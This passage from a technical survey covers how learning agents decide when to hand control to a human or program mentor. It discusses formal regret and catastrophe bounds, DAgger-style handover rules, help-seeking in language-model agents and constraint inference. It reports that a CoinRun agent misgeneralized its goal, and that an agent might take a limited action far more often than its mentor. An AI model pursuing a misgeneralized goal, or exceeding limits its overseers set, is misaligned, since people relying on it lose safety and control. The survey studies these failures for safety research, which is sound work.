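Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 and, in the list, the courier went fast at a density of 0.25 and slow at 0.40. Today's density is 0.28. If the default learner proposes the fast route, the nearest state where the courier went fast is 0.03 away, which is within $\varepsilon$, so the robot goes. If it proposes the slow route, the nearest state where the courier went slow is 0.12 away, so the robot asks for help. Whether a state counts as familiar therefore depends on the action the agent is about to take.

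The agent also queries on randomly chosen steps, so that the default learner gets unbiased examples of the mentor's choices.

The default learner makes few mistakes, but its training does not limit how bad they are. The distance test does. The agent acts without help only if the mentor took the same action in a state at most $\varepsilon$ away, so by local generalization the action adds a risk of at most $L\varepsilon$. The test alone would not be enough, because an agent that made a mistake on every step could still add a risk of up to $TL\varepsilon$.

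### From prediction to safety to reward

The proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to another. Any sufficiently good default learner can therefore replace the one in the papers. The figures below are for a million steps and a one-dimensional state, and they leave out constants and logarithms.

The starting point is ordinary prediction, in which the learner guesses the mentor's action at every step and then sees the right answer. A simple method gives every policy in the class a weight and lowers the weights of policies that guess wrong. The mentor's own policy is in the class and is always right, so the number of mistakes is at most the Littlestone dimension, or, with smooth states, about the VC dimension times $\log T$ plus $1/\sigma$.

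Suppose the learner sees the right answer on only $k$ of the $T$ steps, chosen at random. Because these steps are a fair sample, the learner's total number of mistakes is about $T/k$ times the number it makes on them. With $k$ at about 32,000, the learner makes about 32 mistakes in a million steps.

*Avoiding catastrophe.* The distance test limits the added risk of each mistake to $L\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $L = 1$, 32 mistakes add a total risk of at most 0.032. The test adds few queries. When the agent asks even though the proposed action was right, the state is more than $\varepsilon$ away from every listed state with the same answer, and only about 1,000 such states fit between 0 and 1 for each action. Most of the queries are for training.

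*Earning reward.* In the last problem the agent's actions determine its future states, and it should earn nearly as much as the mentor. The algorithm stays the same. Write $\rho(s)$ for the reward that the mentor's action earns in state $s$, and $s_t^m$ for the states that the mentor would have reached from the same starting point. Plaut and colleagues split the regret into two sums:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[\rho(s_t^m) - \rho(s_t)\right] \;+\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[\rho(s_t) - r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

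The $\rho(s_t)$ terms cancel, which leaves the mentor's reward minus the agent's. The first sum, called state-based regret, measures how much worse the agent's situations are than the mentor's. The second, called action-based regret, measures how much worse the agent acts in the situations it is in. If the agent enters Hell and the mentor enters Heaven, the action-based regret is at most 1, because all actions are equally bad after the first step, but the state-based regret is nearly $T$. Standard online learning counts only the action-based regret.

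The action-based part is easy to bound because the agent takes a wrong action about 32 times, and each wrong action can reduce its reward by at most 1.

The proof of the state-based part relies on the safety guarantee holding for every admissible $\mu$ at once. Let $\mu_t(s,a)$ be the probability that the next state falls in any chosen set of states, so that a "catastrophe" means landing outside that set. The guarantee implies that, over the whole run, the agent's mistakes change the probabilities of landing in such sets by at most 0.03 in total. So at every step, the distribution of the agent's states is within 0.03 of the mentor's. The expected reward per step therefore differs by at most 0.03, and the total over a million steps differs by at most about 32,000.

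Local generalization has to hold for the transition probabilities here, so that the mentor's actions in similar states lead to similar futures, but it doesn't have to hold for the reward. The argument also works for any cost that the agent never sees. If each step costs up to 1, the agent's total cost exceeds the mentor's by at most about the same 32,000. This bound is weak when the budget is small, but it applies to every such cost.

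### How many questions

In $n$ dimensions, with $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$, the number of queries and the regret in reward both grow like

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

and the added risk of catastrophe shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. For a million steps, again without constants and logarithms and with $L = 1$, this gives:

| Dimensions | Distance threshold $\varepsilon$ | Queries | Wrong actions | Added risk of catastrophe |
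|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 32,000 | 32 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 320,000 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 530,000 | 2 | 0.5 |

The agent asks for help on about 3% of steps in one dimension and on more than half in ten, where the bound still allows an added risk of about 50%. These figures improve very slowly with more steps. Reducing the query rate to 1% takes about $10^8$ steps in one dimension and about $10^{44}$ in ten. Plaut and colleagues describe the bounds as only barely sublinear when $n$ is large.

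For a million steps in one dimension, the earlier paper's bounds come to about 100,000 queries, three times as many, but an added risk of only about 0.01.

The agent has to cover the whole space with its questions, and at a fixed spacing, the number of questions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A robot's camera input has thousands of dimensions unless someone finds a compact description of what the robot sees. Plaut and colleagues expect that recordings of the mentor, collected in advance, could greatly reduce the number of questions, since the agent would no longer have to cover the space by asking.

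Their algorithm also needs to measure distances perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, something nobody has. If the measure makes a new situation look familiar, the agent acts without asking for help and the bound on the damage no longer holds. The theory also assumes that the agent observes the complete state. Two streets may look identical to a robot that can't see behind a parked van, but the courier, who knows that children play on one of them, would treat them differently.

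Computation is a further obstacle. To keep a weight for every policy, the algorithm replaces the class with a finite list of representative policies. This list has at most $(41T)^d$ policies, where $T$ is the number of steps and $d$ is the VC dimension. For a million steps, this bound is 41 million if $d = 1$ and about $10^{76}$ if $d = 10$. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It does show that an agent can, in principle, earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an environment with infinitely many states, permanent errors and no resets, and they know of no earlier guarantee of this.

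### Other ways to use a mentor

Other theories of asking for help rely on different knowledge. Kosoy's delegative agent has a finite list of hypotheses about its environment and its mentor. In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019), the agent can ask what would happen if it followed a policy of its choice. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), the agent plans for the worst plausible case. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), an imitator asks for help when plausible models of the mentor make different predictions.

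| Theory | Main assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | Local generalization, a learnable class of mentor policies | Reward close to the mentor's, sublinear queries |
| Kosoy | Finitely many states and hypotheses, a mentor that never enters a trap | Reward close to the best possible, few queries |
| Maillard and colleagues | Finitely many states, trial runs on request | Regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ in a large class of environments |
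| Cohen and Hutter | The true environment is on a countable list | In the limit, at least the mentor's value; no unprecedented events, with high probability |
| Cohen and colleagues | The mentor's policy is on a countable list | Events that are very unlikely under the mentor stay unlikely |

In the approach of Maillard and colleagues, the agent learns about consequences from trial runs, whereas a mentor's action gives it advice. The agent needs only about $\log T$ steps of trial runs, but someone has to be able to produce them without doing the damage they are meant to reveal, for example in an accurate simulator. Plaut and colleagues add that the bounds depend on a parameter that measures roughly how bad an irreversible action can be. In the worst case, both the regret and the number of trial runs grow in proportion to $T$.

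### Doing better than the mentor

Kosoy's agent uses the mentor only to find out which actions are safe, so it can expect to get more reward than the mentor, unlike an agent that only copies the mentor's actions. It knows the reward of every state. At regular intervals, it randomly picks one of its remaining hypotheses, in proportion to their probabilities, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the mentor would never take that action in the current state. If so, it lets the mentor decide. Otherwise it acts, since the mentor never takes an action that leads to a trap. Observations gradually lower the probability of false hypotheses, and the agent drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

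The mentor can therefore be quite poor, taking the best action only 1% of the time, as long as everything else it does is safe in the long run. If the agent plans about a million steps ahead, its regret against the *best* policy is of order 32,000 and the number of handovers is of order 32, ignoring constants. The handovers number a thousandth of the queries in the theory of Plaut and colleagues, because a short list of hypotheses is much easier to narrow down than a continuous space.

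However, the worst-case bounds also grow at least as fast as $N^{1.5}$, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, the agent would have to plan more than $10^{12}$ steps ahead before the bound on regret was informative.

Cohen and Hutter drop the limits on the number of states and hypotheses. Their agent assigns a probability to each model in an infinite list of world models, and considers only the most probable ones that together hold a share $\beta$ of the total probability, say 95%. It chooses the policy with the highest reward in the worst of these models. To decide whether to ask for help, it samples a world model and a model of the mentor according to their probabilities. It defers to the mentor if the mentor's reward in the sampled world would exceed the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case reward is zero.

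This pessimism protects the agent from events that nobody has described to it. Suppose the robot has never crossed the railway line. One model on its list matches the real world exactly, except that crossing the line ends all reward forever. Until the robot crosses, its observations cannot distinguish this model from the true one. If $\beta$ is high enough, the model stays among those the robot takes seriously, and every plan that crosses the line has a worst case of zero. So the robot either finds another plan or asks the mentor.

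The probability that the agent ever sets such a precedent by itself is at most $(1-\beta)/w_E$, where $w_E$ is the initial probability of the model in which the event $E$ ends all reward. If $w_E$ is one in a million, $\beta$ has to be 0.99999999 for this bound to be 1%. The argument doesn't depend on $E$ being bad, so it also applies to harmless events, and a very pessimistic robot will avoid a newly opened footpath until the courier has led the way.

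The guarantee on reward is that, in the limit, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's from the agent's present position. An agent already in Hell meets that standard, so only the result about precedents protects the agent from ending up there. Cohen and Hutter also do not say how quickly the agent's performance approaches the mentor's, and computing the agent's beliefs is intractable unless the list of models is very simple.

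Both agents outperform the mentor by taking some of its actions more often than it does. In an example from Cohen and Hutter, the mentor chooses heads or tails with equal probability at every step, although heads earns 1 and tails only 0.5. The pessimistic agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however high $\beta$ is. That is an improvement if heads is simply better, but it is dangerous if the mentor had a reason to limit how often it chose heads. If the courier takes the fast route on only 30% of mornings to stay within a budget, an agent that checks only whether the mentor might ever take a route will treat both routes as safe. It may then take the fast route every morning, at a cost of 1 against a budget of 0.3.

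### Errors the mentor rarely makes

A mentor with a tiny chance of error causes a related problem. Suppose the courier has a one-in-a-billion chance of stepping into a trap. Because that chance isn't zero, Kosoy's agent counts the action as safe. If the action also looks rewarding, the agent may take it at the first opportunity.

Michael Cohen raised this objection in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), his forum post on the imitator. Kosoy agreed that the proof assumes the mentor has exactly zero probability of taking an unsafe action, but thought the result extends easily to a mentor who takes unsafe actions with a small probability $\delta$, if $\delta$ is much smaller than the mentor's chance of taking the best action. The agent could then tell unsafe actions from the best one by how often the mentor takes them. Its designers would need to know both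 probabilities to get the best regret bound. Cohen wanted a guarantee that doesn't require them to know how often the mentor errs. Kosoy attributed the difference to the agents' goals, since an agent that is supposed to do better than its mentor needs stronger assumptions than one that only imitates.

The imitator of Cohen and colleagues is designed to respect how often the mentor takes each action. It keeps a probability for each model of the mentor and uses only the models that are not too improbable compared with the leading ones, with the cut-off set by a parameter $\alpha$. It takes each action with the *lowest* probability that any of these models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks the mentor to act.

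Suppose two models of the courier remain, one in which the courier takes the fast route on 30% of mornings and one in which the figure is 20%. The robot chooses each route with the lowest probability that either model gives it, which is 0.2 for the fast route and 0.7 for the slow one, and asks with the remaining probability of 0.1. As long as the true model is among those remaining, the robot is never more likely to choose an action without asking than the courier is to take it, so it would choose to enter the one-in-a-billion trap with probability at most one in a billion.

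The true model stays in this group for the whole run with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, where $w$ is its initial probability. The designers have to guess $w$ to set $\alpha$, but they don't need to estimate how often the mentor makes mistakes. A smaller $\alpha$ is safer and leads to more queries, because more models have to agree.

When the robot asks with probability $\theta$, the courier's choices add to the probability of each action, so the total can be up to $1+\theta$ times the courier's probability of that action. In the example, if the 30% model is true, the robot ends up on the slow route with probability 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.77, which is 1.1 times the courier's 0.7. These factors can multiply from step to step, so the guarantee becomes much weaker over a long run. Cohen and colleagues prove that the sum of $\theta^3$ over all steps is finite on average, so queries become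 rare, but their expected number over the first $t$ steps can still grow as fast as $t^{2/3}$.

The resulting bound on bad events is extremely loose. With two actions, $w = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.01$ and just 1,000 steps, it is informative only about events whose probability under the mentor is below roughly $10^{-34{,}000}$. The theorem is most useful for events that the mentor would never cause, because the bound is then zero as long as the true model stays in the group.

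In a small test, the imitator did far better than the theory guarantees. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each client wants a particular mix of features and leaves once the recommendations clearly follow a different mix. The imitator started with about half a million models of the travel agent. Over 32,768 steps, about three-eighths of which brought a request, it asked for help about 487 times on average. No client left in any of the 20 runs. The theoretical limit on the sum of $\theta^3$ in this example is about $10^{50}$.

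In that test, the true model was on the list by design. The Bayesian theories all rely on this assumption in some form, and Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy is in a class the agent knows. But no computer model matches a human mentor exactly. Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that if the best approximation on the list rarely causes some bad event, the imitator will rarely cause it too, but they have not proved this.

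## Practical rules for handing control to the mentor

Engineers lack the perfect distance measure and the complete list of models that the guarantees for agents that ask for help require. So their systems estimate when the agent is about to go wrong and then give the mentor control, often for many steps at a time. Researchers call a method agent-gated (or robot-gated) if the agent decides when to hand over control, and human-gated if the mentor watches and decides when to take over.

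Most of these methods are variants of DAgger with a handover rule meant to stop the half-trained learner before it does damage. The rules use no cost signal and no limit on cost. Papers usually call a method safe if the agent fails less often in experiments, and the definition of failure differs between experiments.

### Disagreement and doubt

An agent can hand control to the mentor when it expects the mentor to act differently. In SafeDAgger, the version from *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016), a second network uses the driving network's internal features to predict whether the car's steering differs from the mentor's by more than a threshold. This second network needs the mentor's actions for training, but not to make predictions on the road.

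They tested the rule in a racing simulator, where the mentor was a program that knew the exact positions of all the cars. Steering ranged from −1 to 1, and the threshold amounted to a difference of 0.05. A cloned driver completed its test laps with the mentor in control 7% of the time on empty tracks and 11% in traffic. After three rounds of extra training on the states where the second network had predicted disagreement, the car completed the laps without the mentor. Safe driving here means not crashing or leaving the track, but the rule checks only for agreement about steering, not braking.

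Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, object that any single threshold on the difference between the learner's and mentor's actions is too strict far from danger and too lax near it, since a steering difference of 0.05 is harmless on an empty road but dangerous next to a wall. Their learner is a group of networks that all predict the mentor's action. The networks nearly agree in states like those in the training data, and their predictions scatter elsewhere. The learner acts only if this scatter, called doubt, is below one threshold and the networks' average action is within another threshold of the mentor's.

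The full rule needs the mentor's action at every step, because the mentor either acts or provides an action for comparison. It makes training safer but doesn't save the mentor any work. The doubt test alone can run without the mentor.

Doubt measures how unfamiliar a state is, not how dangerous it is. Menda and colleagues argue that a mentor who keeps a margin from danger rarely visits the states next to it, so unfamiliar states are more likely to be dangerous. They accept that this fails where the task requires going close to danger. For example, a delivery robot that drives through a narrow gap between parked cars every morning may have little doubt there, but it can still scratch a car.

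They compared the two tests on a simulated pendulum that the learner had to balance, setting the thresholds so that each test let the learner act in the same share of states. The doubt test let the learner act in states close to the mentor's recordings. The disagreement test also let it act in scattered regions, many of them dangerous, where its action matched the mentor's by chance. On a simulated running robot, the doubt test again produced a better learner for the same loss of score during training. That experiment had no definition of an unsafe state, so they used the score as a proxy for safety.

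### The risk of failing the task

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, address the problem of familiar but difficult places. They keep the doubt test, which they call novelty, and add an estimate of risk:

$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - \hat{Q}(s,a)$$

Here $\hat{Q}$ is the estimated probability, discounted for delay, that the robot reaches its goal if it takes action $a$ and carries on alone. The robot learns $\hat{Q}$ from earlier attempts, so it needs a signal that shows when the task is complete. It hands control to the mentor if either novelty or risk is too high. It takes control back once its risk is below the median of past values and its action is close to the mentor's.

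The user sets the thresholds indirectly, by choosing how often the robot may ask for help. With a target of 1% of steps, each threshold is set at the top 1% of the values recorded in earlier states. This budget limits how often the robot interrupts the mentor rather than how much harm it does. Because each test gets its own 1%, the robot can ask almost twice as often as the target suggests. In the main experiment, novelty triggered a handover on 1.15% of steps and risk on another 0.79%.

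In that experiment, a simulated arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. Every method started from the same 30 demonstrations, and the interactive methods then trained for 10,000 steps. LazyDAgger is a version of SafeDAgger that waits longer before returning control to the learner, to avoid rapid switching. In HG-DAgger, the mentor decides when to take over.

| Method | Handovers per training episode | Mentor's actions per training episode | Successes alone | Successes with help |
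|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | none | none | 24 of 100 | not tested |
| SafeDAgger | 3.9 | 20 | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.5 | 13 | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.5 | 20 | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.9 | 44 | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

ThriftyDAgger interrupted the mentor least but left the mentor in control longest, so its learner had more of the mentor's actions to copy. Both tests seem to matter, since without either one the robot succeeded alone in only 49 of 100 attempts. Failure meant not finishing in time, which is a mild harm. 20 successes in 20 attempts can't establish a low failure rate, because a robot that fails 14% of the time would succeed in all 20 attempts in about one of every 20 experiments.

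### A tube around the mentor's path

The tests so far depend on networks that are still learning. *TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) instead fixes the boundary before training starts. It runs the mentor from many starting points and, for each moment of the task, computes an ellipsoid that should contain all the states the mentor could be in. Together the ellipsoids form a tube, which had a confidence level of 80% in the experiments. The mentor takes over when the learner gets too far from the tube's centre, for example past 80% of the radius, and hands back control when the state is within 50%.

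A safe state is one that the mentor might plausibly be in at the same moment. Engineers who know where the hazards are can check that the tube avoids them, but the method doesn't require this. It does need a measure of how far the task has progressed. For example, a delivery robot that had waited a minute for a traffic light would be in an ordinary place, but outside the part of the tube for that minute. If the tube is too narrow, the mentor does nearly everything and the method turns into behaviour cloning. If it is too wide, the learner stops improving too early in training.

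Lemmel and colleagues counted how often control switched between learner and mentor before the learner could reach a set score alone. The mentors were trained programs, and the figures are averages over five runs.

| Simulated task | LazyDAgger | EnsembleDAgger | TubeDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged walker | 242 | 220 | 187 |
| Running robot | 536 | 109 | 84 |
| Pendulum | 1,426 | 284 | 32 |
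| Double pendulum | 2,327 | 0 | 0 |

An appendix gives different counts for the same comparison, such as 10 instead of 187 for TubeDAgger on the four-legged walker. TubeDAgger has the lowest count or ties for it in both versions, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact counts. On the walker, though, the gaps in the table are smaller than the variation between runs.

Gao and colleagues point out that fewer handovers may reduce cost, but withholding help the robot needs can make it less safe, so fewer handovers are not evidence of safety. On the running robot, TubeDAgger's final learner also scored only about 9,100, compared with 10,200 for LazyDAgger and 10,800 for EnsembleDAgger. The method is supposed to need no tuning for each task, but the margins still affected its score. When the mentor took over only at the edge of the tube and returned control at 90% of the radius, the running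 robot scored −340, compared with 7,338 under the 80% and 50% margins.

### When the mentor takes over

A human mentor may notice a hazard that the agent's sensors or networks miss. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane et al., 2018) therefore lets the mentor judge what is safe and decide when to take control. The mentor watches the learner drive, takes the wheel when the situation looks unsafe, and gives it back when the car is out of danger. The learner trains only on the original demonstrations and the mentor's actions during these takeovers.

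Another reason Kelly and colleagues gave the mentor full control is that people steer badly without feedback from the car. In DAgger, a person has to say how they would steer while the learner steers, or while control switches at random between the two, so their labels get worse.

In the main task, a car had to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. On a real vehicle with simulated obstacles, the cloned driver collided once and left the road six times, DAgger's driver collided once and left the road once, and HG-DAgger's did neither. But each drove only about a kilometre, and Kelly and colleagues say the data are too limited to support strong statistical conclusions.

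HG-DAgger also uses the mentor's takeovers to set a threshold for the learner's doubt, which it measures by how much the learner's networks disagree. It records the doubt at each takeover and sets the threshold to the average of the last quarter of these values. In simulation, the trained learner had 7.5 collisions per kilometre when it started in states above the threshold, compared with 0.6 when it started below. An agent could use such a threshold to decide when to ask for help, though the experiment only used it to assess the trained learner.

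*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) has the agent, instead of the mentor, decide when the mentor takes over. The agent learns a score that is low for the mentor's actions and high where the mentor would probably step in, and it requests help when the score is high. As its actions come to match the mentor's, it requests help less often.

Human gating requires constant attention. Hoque and colleagues had ten people supervise three simulated robots at once, each threading rings. With HG-DAgger, participants spent all their time watching, and the robots completed 5.1 tasks on average. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2, and between requests the participants also found 33 pairs in a card-matching game. Asking for help more often didn't improve results either. SafeDAgger interrupted people 22 times per session, compared with 8 for ThriftyDAgger,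 and its robots completed only 3 tasks.

### Mentors who react late

Kelly and colleagues warn that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where a person can't recognise danger and react quickly. Even people who could react in time often don't. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) list several reasons in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*: the mentor may be distracted, a small error may become visible only after it has built up, and a mentor who has seen the learner recover before may wait to see if it does again.

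Handing over control late also affects what the learner learns. If a robot veers off its path and the mentor takes control just before it hits a tree, the recording shows how to avoid trees but not how to stay on the path.

Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of late interventions by training a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger on three equal-sized sets of interventions. A program acted as the mentor and stepped in once the learner's recent errors added up to more than a threshold, so a higher threshold meant a later intervention. The learner's reward fell from 4,165 with short delays to 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long ones. The measure of runs that ended early rose from 2.14 with short delays to 6.69 with long ones.

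A mentor who steps in late would probably also cause HG-DAgger to learn too high a doubt threshold, because by then the car has drifted into less familiar states and the recorded doubt is higher. Kelly and colleagues found that raising the threshold by a fairly small factor made dangerous parts of the road count as safe.

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to have the mentor grade each intervention on a four-point scale, from a prompt correction of a minor mistake to a takeover that came too late to prevent a crash. The learner uses the timing and grades to work out which earlier actions to avoid. With human mentors in a highway simulator, this cut the share of runs that ended in a crash or off the road from 85% to 34%, or to 58% with rough grades. At an intersection, the improvement was much smaller, from 45% to 40%.

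### Recognising trouble in time

Agent-gated methods don't need constant supervision, but they work only if the agent notices in time that something is wrong. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen et al., 2024) studied an agent that often failed to notice this. The agent played CoinRun, a video game in which it earns its reward by reaching a coin. In training the coin was always at the far right of the level, so the agent learned to run right. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent jumped over it and kept going. This is called goal misgeneralization, where the agent remains competent but pursues a goal that matched the real one only in training.

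A second agent, trained on the new levels, served as the mentor. Trinh and colleagues tried five rules for when the agent should ask for help, all based on uncertainty in its action probabilities. Under one such rule, for example, the agent asks when its preferred action has a low probability. They set the thresholds from values recorded in training and tested each rule on 1,000 levels. The agent did better with each of the five rules than without help. But it asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely at the coin itself.

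They then tried a detector trained to recognise unusual inputs. It did barely better than the uncertainty rules when applied to the raw image, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. It did clearly better when applied to the agent's internal features, but only about as well as asking at random moments. Random asking beat all five uncertainty rules. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random asking works because some requests come early, before the agent has made its mistake.

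The agent apparently asked so late because its internal features contained no trace of the coin, which it had never needed to look for in training. The evidence comes from two policies that were trained directly on the new levels to decide when to ask, which a real agent could not do. The policy that saw the image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that saw only the agent's internal features asked less often when the coin was present (6.1% of steps, against 13.4% when it was absent) and had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often were. Both policies did far better than any of the practical rules.

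Every test based on what the agent has learned has this problem. SafeDAgger's second network reads the driving network's features, so it can't react to a hazard that those features leave out. Several networks trained on the same levels would probably all learn to run right, and their agreement would look like confidence. The distance test with proved bounds would have the same problem if it measured distance in such features.

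### Meeting the mentor for the first time

Most of the methods above can adjust their rules while they work with the mentor. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting where the agent cannot. In its benchmark, YRC-Bench (for "yield and request control"), an agent first masters its training tasks alone. It then faces changed tasks with a mentor it has not worked with before, and must decide at each step whether it or the mentor should act.

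An agent's score is its reward minus a penalty for each step the mentor takes. The penalty is a fraction $\alpha$ of the mentor's average reward per step, so at $\alpha = 1$ an agent that always hands control to the mentor scores about zero. The benchmark combines the results for several values of $\alpha$ because the burden of providing help varies by application. Errors count only as lost reward, so a fatal mistake lowers the score no more than any other failed task.

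The agent has to set its threshold for asking the mentor for help before it sees the new tasks. Danesh and colleagues set it by rehearsing on the training tasks, with a deliberately undertrained copy of the agent as the learner and the fully trained agent as the mentor. The only outside information the rehearsal needs is a rough estimate of how badly the agent will do on the new tasks. Danesh and colleagues left out environments where they could not make the copy suitably weak, and the rehearsal had worked poorly in many of those.

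They compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. No method came first in more than three environments. Asking at random, at a rate chosen in the rehearsal, again beat more elaborate rules in several environments. The detector of unusual inputs had an advantage over uncertainty rules in CoinRun, but did worse than those rules in 10 of the 19 environments.

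Danesh and colleagues found that choosing the thresholds with full knowledge of the new tasks barely improved results in most environments. Replacing the threshold rules with a neural network trained on the new tasks with the mentor present improved results substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. A single measure of doubt or novelty seems too crude for deciding when help is worth asking for. As in CoinRun, the trained network usually did better with the raw observations than with the agent's internal features alone.

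### Language models that ask for help

Agents built on language models face the same decision when they work for people. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) treats it as a comparison of two costs. Suppose a mistake costs $c_w$, a person's attention costs $c_\ell$, and the model is right with probability $p$. If the person always gets it right, the model should hand over the decision when

$$(1-p)\,c_w > c_\ell$$

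If a mistake is ten times as bad as interrupting the person, the model should ask whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 10%. A model that is wrong 20% of the time but estimates its chance of error at 5% will go ahead when it should ask. The study found that models differ widely in how readily they ask, even within one family, and that neither size nor architecture explains the differences. An engineer who replaces one model with another may therefore unintentionally change how often the system asks.

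In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a weaker model keeps updating its estimate of its own chance of success as it works, and passes the task to a stronger model when doing so has the higher expected value. The method has a regret bound that depends on how accurate the estimates are, and simulations confirmed that the method fails when the estimates are poor. It is still unknown whether the uncertainty signals of current language models are accurate enough.

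Some tasks can't be done without asking for information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) removes information that an agent needs and tests whether it notices. With complete information, the frontier models tested in April 2026 passed 75–89% of the tasks. When they had to decide whether to ask for what was missing, they passed only 4–24%. The benchmark scores both the share of an agent's questions that were needed and the share of needed questions that it asked, so asking about everything doesn't earn a high score. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on a reward based on this score improved both its questions and its results, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of task.

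## Inferring the constraint from the mentor's behaviour

An agent that asks a mentor for help learns one action at a time and has to keep asking. Constraint inference, also called inverse constrained reinforcement learning, aims to work out the rule behind the mentor's actions so that the agent can apply it by itself, even in tasks that no mentor has shown it.

### Evidence from what the mentor avoids

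Suppose the courier would earn a reward of 2 by taking an alley, 1 by taking the high street and 0 by taking the ring road, and takes the high street every day. The ring road's lower reward is enough to explain why the courier avoids it. But the alley would earn more than the high street, so if the courier wants reward, a constraint probably explains why the courier never takes the alley.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) uses a mentor's trajectories to infer a constraint that several tasks share. If the mentor is optimal, every possible trajectory that earns more reward than the mentor's must break the constraint somewhere. The method samples such trajectories and looks for a set of unsafe states that each of them enters and the mentor's trajectories avoid.

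Scobee and Sastry (2020) worked with probabilities instead. They assumed that a mentor is more likely to choose trajectories with more reward. If $C$ is the set of forbidden states, a trajectory $\tau$ that avoids $C$ has probability

$$P(\tau \mid C) = \frac{e^{r(\tau)}}{Z(C)}$$

where $r(\tau)$ is its total reward and $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{r}$ over all trajectories that avoid $C$. Forbidding a state that the mentor never visited removes terms from $Z(C)$, so the recorded trajectories become more probable. The method adds forbidden states one at a time, always choosing the one that raises this probability most, and stops when the gain is small.

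With nothing forbidden, the courier would choose the high street with probability 24%. Forbidding the alley raises this to 73%, while forbidding the ring road raises it only to 27%, so the method forbids the alley first. Forbidding the ring road as well then raises the probability to 100%. Unless the threshold stops it earlier, the method ends up forbidding every road the courier never took. It can also only forbid a state entirely. A courier who goes fast on 30% of mornings has used both routes, so the method would forbid neither.

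Malik and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to continuous states. They trained a neural network to estimate the probability that each action is safe in each state, and multiplied these probabilities along a trajectory. George Papadopoulos and George Vouros point out in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* that this is very strict, since one doubtful step can make a whole trajectory count as unsafe. Even if the network gives each of 100 steps a 99% probability of being safe, the product is only 37%.

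### A game between a learner and a constraint player

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) treats constraint inference as a game between a constrained learner that seeks reward and a second player that chooses the cost function. With one task and a known reward, the game goes as follows.

1. The constraint player starts with some cost function $c_1$ from a set $\mathcal{C}$ of candidates.
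2. In round $i$, the learner finds the policy $\pi_i$ with the highest reward among those whose expected cost under $c_i$ is no higher than the mentor's. This is an ordinary CMDP, so a price on cost can solve it.
3. The constraint player chooses the cost function that best separates the learner's policies so far from the mentor:

$$c_{i+1} = \arg\max_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \; \frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{i}\left(V_c^{\pi_j} - V_c^{m}\right) - R(c)$$

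4. They repeat steps 2 and 3, and the designer keeps the cost function that does best on validation data.

Here $V_c^m$ is the mentor's expected cost, and $R$ is a penalty that stops the choice from jumping about between rounds.

Suppose the courier takes the fast route on 25% of mornings. If the first cost function is zero everywhere, the robot takes it every morning. Because the robot takes the fast route more often than the courier does, the constraint player puts a cost of 1 on that route. In the next round the robot may incur at most the courier's average cost of 0.25, so it takes the fast route on 25% of mornings.

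The proof uses the same no-regret idea as DAgger, but here the constraint player does the online learning. The mentor's policy is always allowed in step 2, so the learner earns at least as much reward as the mentor. The learner's cost under each round's cost function is also no higher than the mentor's. If the constraint player has low regret, no single candidate cost function, including the true one, would give a much larger average excess of the learner's cost over the mentor's than the functions it chose. So in at least one round, the learner's policy has a true cost close to or below the mentor's.

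The mentor doesn't have to be optimal for this, but the learner must know the reward, and the true cost function must be among the candidates. The proof also ignores errors from having a limited number of recordings, and the guarantee covers only the learner's behaviour, not whether it has found the right constraint. Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot with a limit on its speed or position. When they added noise to the mentor's actions, the method no longer recovered the limit exactly, but the learner still earned more than the mentor and was just as safe.

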